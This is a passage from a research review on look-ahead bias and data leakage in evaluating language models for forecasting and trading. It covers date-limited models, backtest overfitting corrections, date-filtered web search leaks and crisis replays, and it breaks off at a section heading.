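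Modern models can outperform models trained only on older text at answering questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, found that recent reasoning models scored above 90% on questions of historical knowledge and on filling gaps in texts. Talkie did poorly on the gap-filling questions, although it beat GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given setting.

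Some of these models' weakness comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 modern common-sense questions in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computation. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the performance gap between the two models.

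Larger historical models may close more of the gap. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than current models, and the supply of old text is finite.

Yan and colleagues reply that their models are meant to serve as controls, not to replace leading models. A control works best when it is the same size as the model it is compared with. In the planted-question experiments, the same number of copies helped larger models more, so the effect measured in a model with 1.3 billion parameters may understate the effect in a much larger one.

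He et al. use their clean models' performance as a lower bound on what is achievable without leakage. On news from January 2007 to July 2023, trades based on ChronoGPT-Instruct's ratings had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is twice the size and whose training data could have included the outcomes. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is not due to leakage. If a clean version of Llama would do at least as well as ChronoGPT, contamination inflated Llama's ratio by no more than 0.81.

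That assumption is plausible but may not hold. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose training data could also have included the outcomes, reached only 0.38. The figure of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.25 for a period of that length, so "at least 54%" is not a strict statistical bound.

Kakhbod and Li recommend choosing the model according to the task. When the answer is in the supplied text, as in a summary, a large modern model may be better because its memory of later events matters less. When the task is to predict something beyond the text, such as how a share price will react to an earnings call, they see more reason to accept a weaker model trained only on text from before a fixed date.

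## Trading backtests, where memory combines with picking the best of many strategies

Trading backtests can overstate profits both because the model remembers later prices and because the researcher picks the best of many strategies. Masking, FinCAD and date-limited models address only the model's memory. A researcher using a date-limited model can still try a hundred strategies on old data and publish the best, and some of the hundred will look profitable by luck. Statisticians have good corrections for this selection, but they can fail to remove gains that come from remembered prices.

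### How much luck a Sharpe ratio contains

Most trading studies summarise a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe return) / standard deviation of returns

The safe return, which some papers leave out, is what cash or short-term government debt would have earned. A strategy that beats it by 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. For comparison, Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculated a ratio of 0.85 for a fund that tracked the S&P 500 from 2017 to 2025.

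Short tests make the Sharpe ratio unreliable. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√years, so it is about 1 for a one-year test and 0.5 for a four-year test. A strategy with a true ratio of zero has about a one-in-six chance of scoring above 1 in a single year. Gençay estimates that it takes about eleven years of results to distinguish a true ratio of 0.6 from zero at the usual level of confidence.

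### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Luck matters more when a researcher picks the best of many attempts. Suppose N strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and their estimated ratios have a standard deviation of σ. Gençay uses a formula by David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado for the highest estimate that the researcher should expect:

expected best = σ × K(N)

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

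Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.9963) is 2.68, so K is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. If σ is 0.5, which is about what luck alone produces over four years, the best of the 100 should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27, higher than the S&P 500 fund's, even though all 100 strategies are worthless.

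| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio when σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 |

The expected best result rises quickly over the first few strategies tried and more slowly after that, so even a search of ten strategies needs a correction. The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. A hundred small variations on one idea behave more like a handful of strategies, so the formula overstates how much luck contributed to the best one.

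### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado's Deflated Sharpe Ratio compares the winner with this expected best. If S is the winner's Sharpe ratio and S₀ is the expected best from luck, then

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)]

T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are ratios for a single period, such as a day. Skewness measures whether large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. The denominator lowers the result for a profitable strategy that earns steadily but occasionally loses a great deal. The result is roughly the probability that a strategy with a true ratio of S₀ would have had a measured ratio below S. Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

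In one of Gençay's experiments, a language model searched for strategies on five years of data. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio (S) of 1.69, while the expected best from luck over the 102 recorded trials (S₀) was 1.21. For ordinary daily returns, the score is close to Φ[(S − S₀) × √years] with annual figures. This gives Φ(0.48 × √5) = 0.86, so the strategy failed. If the researcher had chosen this strategy in advance and tested no others, S₀ would have been zero and the score would have exceeded 0.999.

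The correction requires an accurate count of trials. A researcher who forgets failed prompts, or never sees them because software discarded them, will undercount the trials and set S₀ too low.

### Splitting history into blocks

Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, López de Prado and Qiji Zhu developed another check, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). It estimates how often the winner in one part of history falls into the bottom half of the candidates in another part. As Gençay applies it, the calculation has four steps:

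1. Line up the returns of all the candidate strategies and cut the history into 16 equal blocks.
2. Choose eight blocks for picking a winner and keep the other eight for testing it.
3. Find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the first eight blocks, and record its rank in the other eight.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of eight blocks, 12,870 in all.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which ln(ω/(1 − ω)) ≤ 0, or equivalently ω ≤ 0.5, where ω is the winner's rank in the test half, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the candidates are equally worthless, the winner lands in the bottom half of the ranking about half the time. A low PBO means that the winner usually ranks in the top half, which can happen even when every strategy loses money.

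A strategy that learns from data can also learn about the test period from training examples dated outside it. Suppose a rule learns to predict returns over the next 20 trading days, and the test period starts on 1 July. The outcome of a training example dated 20 June runs into July, so the rule learns from returns in the test period. Purging deletes such examples from the training data. When the training data also includes dates after the test period, an embargo deletes examples dated just after the test period, because their inputs, such as a 50-day average price, still include prices from the test.

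### Why remembered prices pass these tests

Suppose a language model picks stocks for the ten years from 2014 to 2023, and its only advantage is a rough memory of which companies did well, which gives it a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 every year. Over ten years, the measured Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the highest among 100 of them is expected to be about 0.80. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is then Φ[(1.5 − 0.80) × √10], or about 0.99, and the model's strategy passes easily.

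The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) would be close to zero. The model's training text covers all sixteen blocks, so memory improves the returns in both halves, whichever eight blocks the tester uses to pick the winning strategy. The result is stable, but only within the period that the training text covers.

Memory that all the candidates share is even harder to detect. A researcher who tries 100 prompts on one model may get a similar boost from memory in every trial. The threshold S₀ depends on the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios, so an equal boost to all of them raises the winner's ratio but not the threshold. If some prompts bring out more memory than others, a researcher who picks the best backtest will also tend to pick the prompt that brings out the most.

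The block test could catch memory that helps in only some blocks. A model that has memorized the crash of March 2020 and little else would have an advantage in one block, and its rank might fall on the side of a split that doesn't contain that block. Purging and embargoes do not help, because they remove examples only from the data used to fit a strategy, and the developer has already trained the model on text about every block.

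Gençay tested an extreme version of this problem by giving a strategy the next day's returns. On data from 2017 to 2021, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 1.00. Its Sharpe ratio was even higher, at 51.5, on held-out data from 2022 to 2025, because it had the next day's returns there too. Gençay reports that it also passed the PBO test.

A language model's memory is much weaker and patchier than a list of tomorrow's returns, and it ends near the training cutoff. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a model with a known memory of prices, although it could be done with twin models like those in the planted-outcome experiment.

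### When a language model does the searching

Language models can write and backtest strategies without a person, so many trials can accumulate before anyone looks at a result. Gençay's system therefore records every trial automatically. The model builds each strategy from approved components, such as past returns and trading volume, none of which contains later data. Separate software then runs the backtest and deducts trading costs.

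GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US companies, of which 99 were valid. The winner, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, bet against recent price moves and used trading volume as a second signal. On held-out data from 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and it gained 4.7% in total, while holding equal amounts of all the shares gained 40.8%. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio was a better warning sign than the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which was only 0.01 because the strategy kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

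Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in the same experiment. Its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33 and lost 29%. The results of five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 were more ambiguous. All five produced the same type of strategy, which buys and sells after unusually large price movements, and these strategies made between 26% and 33% on the held-out data. None passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test, with scores from 0.15 to 0.29. The strategies might have some value, but four years of data and 18 trials per search were not enough to establish that. A profit on held-out data is weak evidence by itself, since a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine years in another of Gençay's experiments.

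The approved components keep later prices out of a strategy's inputs, but they cannot remove what the model learned in training. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and its training data may well have included information about which kinds of strategy did well in 2017–2021 and for much of the held-out period. That information should, if anything, have improved its results, so the failures are more convincing.

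Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, moved the correction into the search. After each trial, the system recalculated the best result expected from luck and accepted a strategy only if its result exceeded that bar. This makes it possible to cheat by adding mediocre strategies. Each one raises the trial count, which raises the bar, but also reduces the spread of the results, which lowers the bar by more. With 100 trials and a standard deviation of 0.5, adding 30 strategies with exactly average results lowers the bar from 1.27 to about 1.15, so the winner may now pass without having improved.

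In a simulated attack on 12 recorded searches, adding 30 near-average strategies lowered the bar by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the drop to 0.05, and preventing the bar from ever going down eliminated it.

Gençay ran 53 searches with a budget of about 100 strategies each. All 16 searches without the bar reported a winning strategy. Of the 37 with the bar, 36 reported that no strategy qualified. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on held-out data, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The intervals for all the other selected strategies also included zero.

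These intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large advantages. The experiment also contained no strategy known to work, so it cannot show how often the bar rejects good ones. The bar is probably too strict, because 100 of the models' strategies behaved like only six to eight independent ones. Adjusting for this would have lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36.

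Henry Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, took a different approach and limited access to the final test data. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary software tests them on an early period and then on a later one. A rule that passes both can go to a final period, which the researcher may open only once. The paper lists every search, including the failures:

| What the search covered | Rules or hypotheses tested | Outcome |
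| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight options on the S&P 500, proposed by a language model | 40 | None passed the first stage |
| Simple daily rules for eight funds | 232 | Four passed the first stage, none the second |
| Hourly bets on the price of bitcoin | 138 | None passed; one apparent success had used later data |

A language model proposed one rule that reached the final period. The rule was to sell same-day options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, only on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first period, 3.34 in the second and 0.26 in the last. A researcher who had stopped after two periods would have reported a strong result that new data appeared to confirm.

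Two findings survived across about two dozen searches. Shares with more trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse afterwards, and the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. Zhang presents both as research findings rather than trading strategies, and does not credit a language model with proposing either.

The 232 simple rules also show how market conditions can be mistaken for skill. All four that passed the first stage used the same signal, but some bought after a 20-day rise and others after a 20-day fall. If opposite rules both make money, the signal is probably worthless and the market was going up.

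### Results outside the training window

A trading agent that relies on remembered prices may perform worse after its model's training cutoff, but a fall in performance could also have other causes. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to hold market conditions constant. They tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, over the middle two quarters of 2021 and the last two of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the earlier period and 13.4% in the later one. The agents' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were between 51% and 62% lower.

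Two periods with the same overall market return can still differ in which companies led the rise and how smoothly prices moved. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from only six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 2, so a fall from 2 to 1 could easily be due to chance. Five agents that use the same model and trade in the same market do not provide five independent tests. In Yan and colleagues' date-limited models, later text added 0.45 to the Sharpe ratio, which is far too little to detect by comparing two six-month periods.

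Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the information the agents received, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements. The agents kept between 69% and 82% of their original predictions. The researchers attribute this to memory, but an agent that nearly always says "buy" would also keep most of its predictions.

Their most direct evidence comes from training two small models on share data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. This shows that exposure to the answers can inflate the measured accuracy of market forecasts, though deliberate training on share data is a much more intensive form of exposure than training on news.

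*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used a similar design and included simple trading rules for comparison. Language models managed portfolios of five large technology companies from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding all five returned about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
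| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The language models' results fell by 15 to 22 points. Random trading, which involves no memory, fell by 10 points, and the moving-average rule improved by 10. Market conditions can therefore change results by 10 points in either direction, even when buying and holding earns the same in both periods.

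Benhenda also tested three commercial models whose developer, PiT-Inference, gives them a cutoff of January 2020. Their results changed by only 0.3 to 1.3 points between the two periods, which supports the memory explanation. But the smallest model returned within 0.3 points of buying and holding in both periods, and a model that held all five shares throughout would look equally stable. The study is suggestive at best, because it covers only five stocks and one period on each side.

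### Longer tests and more companies

A strategy's advantage can also disappear while the model's memory is unchanged. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two well-known agents, FinMem and FinAgent, using a backtesting system built for the paper, called FINSABER. Published tests of such agents usually covered less than two years and often fewer than ten companies.

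The original FinMem paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla from October 2022 to April 2023. A repeat of that test gave 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. A longer test covered 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each company's data allowed. For Tesla, FinMem's ratio was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 from buying and holding. For Netflix, FinMem's ratio was 0.29, compared with 0.62 from buying and holding.

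Testing on famous companies makes trading strategies look better than they are, because those companies became famous by doing well. When Li, Kim and colleagues chose companies at random from historical lists that included firms that later failed, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

Nearly all of this longer period came before the GPT-4o models' training cutoff, so the agents lost their advantage on years that the models had probably read about. That points to selective testing in the original papers, which used a short period and a few famous companies, rather than to memory that ran out. It also shows that a contaminated backtest is not always profitable. The agents took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell, the opposite of what a useful memory of the market's direction would produce.

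*From Knowing to Doing (2026)* describes a benchmark that could help separate these explanations. Its agents trade shares in large Chinese companies using only prices and measures calculated from them, with four levels of masking. Because the agents receive no news or company accounts, any reasoning about a company's brand or industry must come from the model's training.

### Tests after the cutoff and live trading

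Backtesting on recent months avoids most of the memory problem, but the samples are short. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade shares in 20 large US companies from March to June 2025. Buying and holding returned 0.4%. Eight models did better, with returns of up to 2.5%, and five did worse. These results do not support the abstract's claim that most models struggled to beat buying and holding. The simulation charged no trading costs, so the small advantages might disappear in practice.

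The ranking depended heavily on the period. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last between January and April 2025 and first between May and August. All the models did worse than buying and holding in the first period, when prices fell, and better in the second, when prices rose. A researcher who saw only a good period followed by a bad one might easily have blamed the decline on lost memory. The choice of companies also mattered. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it traded five companies and gained 3.2% when it traded ten.

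*LiveTradeBench (2025)* prevented models from relying on remembered outcomes by running them live for 50 days on shares and prediction markets. It found that success in one kind of market did not carry over to the other. Models with high scores on general benchmarks did not reliably trade better either.

The longest record comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of agents between February and August 2026. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded small cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days, and about 16% of them made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models forecast.

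The second group traded cryptocurrency and other contracts from June, mostly with simulated money at live prices. It lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades were profitable, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Of the agents active that week, 15% made money, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders.

Heavy borrowing added to the losses from poor forecasts. The agents typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses by five, in calm and turbulent markets alike. Forced closures, which happen when losses use up the money behind a position, ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of the gross losses. The users' settings also influenced how much risk the agents took. Barton and colleagues found no sign that either group could predict the direction of prices. They did not backtest the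 same agents on older data, so their results cannot show how much a contaminated backtest would have overstated the agents' performance.

### What trading papers report

Two audits suggest that most published backtests lack the information a reader would need to judge them. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 well-known papers and found none that corrected for the number of strategies tried. FinMem chose its agent's attitude to risk by checking which setting earned the most during the test itself. FinCon, another system, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a rule that nobody could have applied when the test began.

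Xu, Wang and colleagues also explain why repeated runs do not solve the selection problem. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times produces 60 results. The correction should count 12 trials if the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, but all 60 if the researcher picks the single best run. The five repeats show how much results vary by chance within one market history, but they do not add new history.

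The larger audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026), covers 91 papers, 75 of which contain a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and the analysis before looking at the answers. Language models then classified each paper and had to support every answer with a quotation, which a program checked against the text. The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang sells research tools in this area.

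| What the 75 papers did | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deducted a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Estimated costs from market data | 7 | 9% |
| Did not discuss leakage from training | 30 | 40% |
| Mentioned it but did not control for it | 24 | 32% |
| Tested after the training cutoff | 14 | 19% |
| Tested live | 6 | 8% |
| Used a date-limited model | 1 | 1% |
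| Corrected for the number of trials | 7 | 9% |

In 51 papers, the test period overlapped the model's training period or the paper gave too little information to tell. Only one of those 51 controlled for memory. Another 23 papers reported a number of trials without correcting for it, but 13 of these counted only repeated runs of the same strategy.

The median test lasted 12 months, and the median Sharpe ratio was 2.0 among the 13 papers that stated one in their abstract or conclusion. A researcher who tried 25 worthless strategies over a single year would expect the best one to score about 2.0, according to the formula for the expected best. Those 13 results may not be due to luck, but a reader cannot rule luck out without knowing the number of trials. Only five of the 75 papers deducted costs, controlled for memory and reported how many trials they had run, and Zhang counted repeated runs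 as trials to reach that figure.

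## Later information in search results and question sets

A model that was not trained on any information about an event, such as a date-limited model, can still be exposed to the outcome during the test. Many forecasting systems search the web before answering, and a test with an as-of date in 2021 has to use today's web, which includes pages written since then. The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes.

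### Date filters on web search

The usual safeguard is a search engine's date filter. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten leading models, limits web search to results from before each forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the "before:" filter to exclude anything after the day the question opened. The searches returned 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. A language model rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (gives the answer).

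For 71% of questions, at least one page contained strong later information (a rating of 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Most of the leaks come from pages that change after publication. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had since updated it to include launches up to 2023. Another result was an unchanged article from 2016 with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Older as-of dates leave more time for such changes. Later information appeared in 46% of pages for questions opened in 2021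 and 27% for those opened in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by having GPT-OSS-120B answer 93 questions from 2025. The model's training ended before 2025, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages rated 3 or 4.

That is close to the most a leak could help. The researchers chose the 93 questions because a page gave the answer, and the model saw about five leaking pages without the 70 or so clean ones that a real search would also return. If the 41% of questions with a revealing page all gained this much and the rest gained nothing, the average score would improve by roughly 0.055, compared with the 0.024 improvement from memory in the planted-outcome experiment.

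Search results can hint at later events even when every page is old and unchanged, because a present-day search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Checking pages one by one would not catch this.

### Contrary evidence from the AIA Forecaster

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that leaks of later information hardly mattered. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, searches the web repeatedly and combines several forecasts. It matched expert human forecasters on questions from ForecastBench. A language model checked 4,411 search responses for leaks and flagged 236. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 1.65% of all responses contained leaks.

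Removing everything flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In what the paper calls the worst case, with the forecast replaced by 50% on every question that had at least five flags, the score was still only 0.1166.

This worst case is less severe than the term suggests, because a question with four flags kept its original forecast even though a single page can give away an answer. If the replaced forecasts were about as good as the average one, a change of 0.0007 means the researchers replaced only about one forecast in 200. The checker also missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample. That sample contained a larger share of flagged responses than the full set, and correcting for this raises the estimated leak rate from 1.65% to about 3%.

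A live test gives better support for the system. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when it made its forecasts, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while market prices scored 0.111. No page could have revealed these outcomes, so search can help a great deal without leaks.

In the same report, Alur and colleagues also ran their system on GPT-OSS-120B, which achieved the best score of any model they tried on a set of market questions. They dismissed the score as a "mirage" after finding that 17% of the model's searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. A low leak rate with one model is therefore weak evidence that another model's rate will be low, even with the same search tools.

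| | El Lahib and colleagues | Alur and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection during search | A date filter | A date limit and a list of blocked pages |
| Material checked | Web pages as they read today | Search responses and passages the forecaster cited |
| What counted as a leak | Any later information, rated by how much it revealed | Clear signs of later knowledge, yes or no |
| How often | 33% of pages had some; 71% of questions had a strong leak | About 1.65% of responses |
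| Test of the effect | Forecasts made from leaking pages alone | Forecasts with flagged material removed or replaced |

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one counts leaks by question and the other by response. If each response independently has a 1.65% chance of containing a leak, a forecaster that reads nine responses has a 14% chance of seeing at least one leak, and one that reads 100 has an 81% chance. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower both figures.

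### Questions that give away their answers

Even without a search, the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday revealed that its answer was "no", and other questions reveal a "yes". One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 includes one on whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes".

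Suppose a tester starts with 100 such questions, each with a 30% probability, and ten of the events have happened so far. The test can include only those ten. A good forecaster scores 0.49 on each, which is worse than someone who always answers 50%. A model that says "yes" to everything with a distant deadline gets a perfect score of zero. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

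One proposed remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could have confirmed its answer by now, whatever that answer turned out to be. This reduces an already small supply of questions.

Questions written from news reports can also hint at their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in the daily-news benchmark from *Are LLMs Prescient?* asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the benchmark and gave it no news. It still answered up to 80% of later four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording probably gives away many of the answers.

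*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) guards against hindsight by fixing the wording of each question before anyone looks at later literature. The same precaution would suit historical replays, because the person writing the briefing may know the outcome.

### Pitfalls that involve no later information

The second half of the catalogue by Paleka and colleagues concerns extrapolation. Even a test without leaks can be a poor guide to how well a model would forecast other events.

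A model can copy human forecasts. A market price from before the as-of date is legitimate information, but repeating it does not show that the model can match humans independently. Alur and colleagues point out that one leading system, which received market prices, scored 0.109 on ForecastBench's market questions. Repeating the prices would have scored 0.096.

Rankings can also reward gambling. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and every event in a test has a two-thirds chance of happening if the first party wins and a one-third chance if the second does. Answering 50% throughout gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Answering two-thirds throughout gives 0.222 if the first party wins and 0.333 if it loses, which is worse on average but better half the time. With many models in a ranking, the top one may simply have guessed the election correctly. Testing on several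 separate periods reduces this risk.

In a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates, one of which was whether a type of event would become more frequent in a given country. Skill at these questions may not carry over to questions about elections or new technology.

### Filtering the live web

Testers who want an open web search can add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter, date limits on data tools, a block on websites that publish the resolutions, and a language model that looks for leaks.

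*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* uses a language model to check every search result and page before the forecaster sees it. On 61 past questions, the check reduced five models' scores from 48–69 to 23–35 out of 100. The drop overstates the leakage in a date-filtered test because the models without the check could search the web with no date limit.

The filter also has access to the correct answer, and in one case it withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, the remaining evidence is biased toward wrong answers.

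Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this by showing their filter the page and the as-of date, but not the question or answer. The filter withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, including legitimate ones whose date was unclear. The checks cost about $1,200 in total. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of them with more reasoning effort, they found only 14 pages that the first check had wrongly let through. Live search results also change over time, so nobody can repeat such a test exactly.

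### Frozen collections

A frozen collection contains only documents saved before the as-of date, so it cannot reveal later events. Wang and colleagues built one from 20 million news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles, and compared it with their filtered web search on 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a Brier score of 0.214 without search, 0.183 with the frozen collection and 0.172 with the filtered web.

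Most of the benefit of search was therefore legitimate. The remaining 0.010 could come from leaks or from company and regulator websites that the news collection lacked. The choice of questions could still cause contamination, since some were written with access to the outcomes.

*Hindcast*, by Ye and colleagues, uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each database query returns only items written before the as-of date. Access to the collection improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179.

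But Ye and colleagues' choice of questions makes these gains hard to interpret. They selected 216 of 3,427 resolved prediction markets, keeping only those for which Reddit contained strong evidence for the side that eventually won. Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions the collection already answers. Because the selection used the outcome, the choice of questions leaks later information even though every post is old. A fair selection would require plenty of discussion of an event, regardless of which outcome the discussion supported.

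The other main drawback of a frozen collection is its narrow coverage. Material from Reddit improved forecasts on sports and awards but worsened them on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Fans' enthusiasm led models away from a reasonable "no". A frozen collection also needs regular additions because newer models have later training cutoffs.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

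ForecastBench and FutureX collect forecasts about events that have not yet happened and score them once the outcomes are known. The outcomes therefore cannot leak through memory, search or the choice of questions.

The results arrive slowly and are hard to compare over time. FutureX sets new questions every week, so comparing scores from different weeks reveals little. The forecasting system in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks. A developer cannot tell from such results whether a small change to a system helped.

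Long-range forecasts are harder to test. In their live test, Alur and colleagues could score only the 64 markets that closed within eleven days. For the 1,750 forecasts on markets still open, they had to measure agreement with market prices instead. A live test of five-year forecasts takes five years, and the model is obsolete by then. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones.

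Tests on rare events need very large samples. If each event in a test has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 2% doubles the true risk, but their expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%. A test would need about 3,100 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Questions about wars and pandemics are rarely independent, because a single war or pandemic can settle hundreds of them.

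## Replays of crises and decisions, and what they show about judgment and safety

A tester can score a forecast against what happened, but can't score a decision that way. If a leader chose to negotiate, nobody observed what an attack would have led to. The tested model and whoever judges its choice may also already know whether the real decision is now considered a good one.

### Why a prudent answer may be a remembered one

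Suppose a tester gives a model the intelligence that President John F. Kennedy had on 16 October 1962, when he learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The model recommends a naval blockade instead of an air strike, along with a private offer to remove American missiles from Turkey, which is close to what Kennedy did. The model may have reasoned carefully about escalation, or it may have repeated accounts of the Cuban missile crisis in its training data.

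The model's training text includes the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. It also includes a widely accepted verdict, that Kennedy was right to resist the advisers who wanted an air strike, and the lesson later writers drew, that a leader should leave an opponent a way to retreat without humiliation. The lesson is the hardest of the three to keep out of a test because books on negotiation repeat it without mentioning Cuba.

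A tester could add crises in which restraint is now widely seen as a mistake, such as Munich in 1938. A habitually cautious model would advise restraint there as well as in the Cuban missile crisis. A model that advises restraint over Cuba but firmness towards Hitler may be repeating the accepted verdict on each crisis. But the facts of the two crises differ, so a good adviser without hindsight might also give different advice in each.

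Contamination can make a model look more prudent, but it can also lead the model to recommend riskier actions. A model trained on accounts of Khrushchev backing down could recommend a harsher ultimatum than anyone could have justified at the time.

### Replaying the world wars

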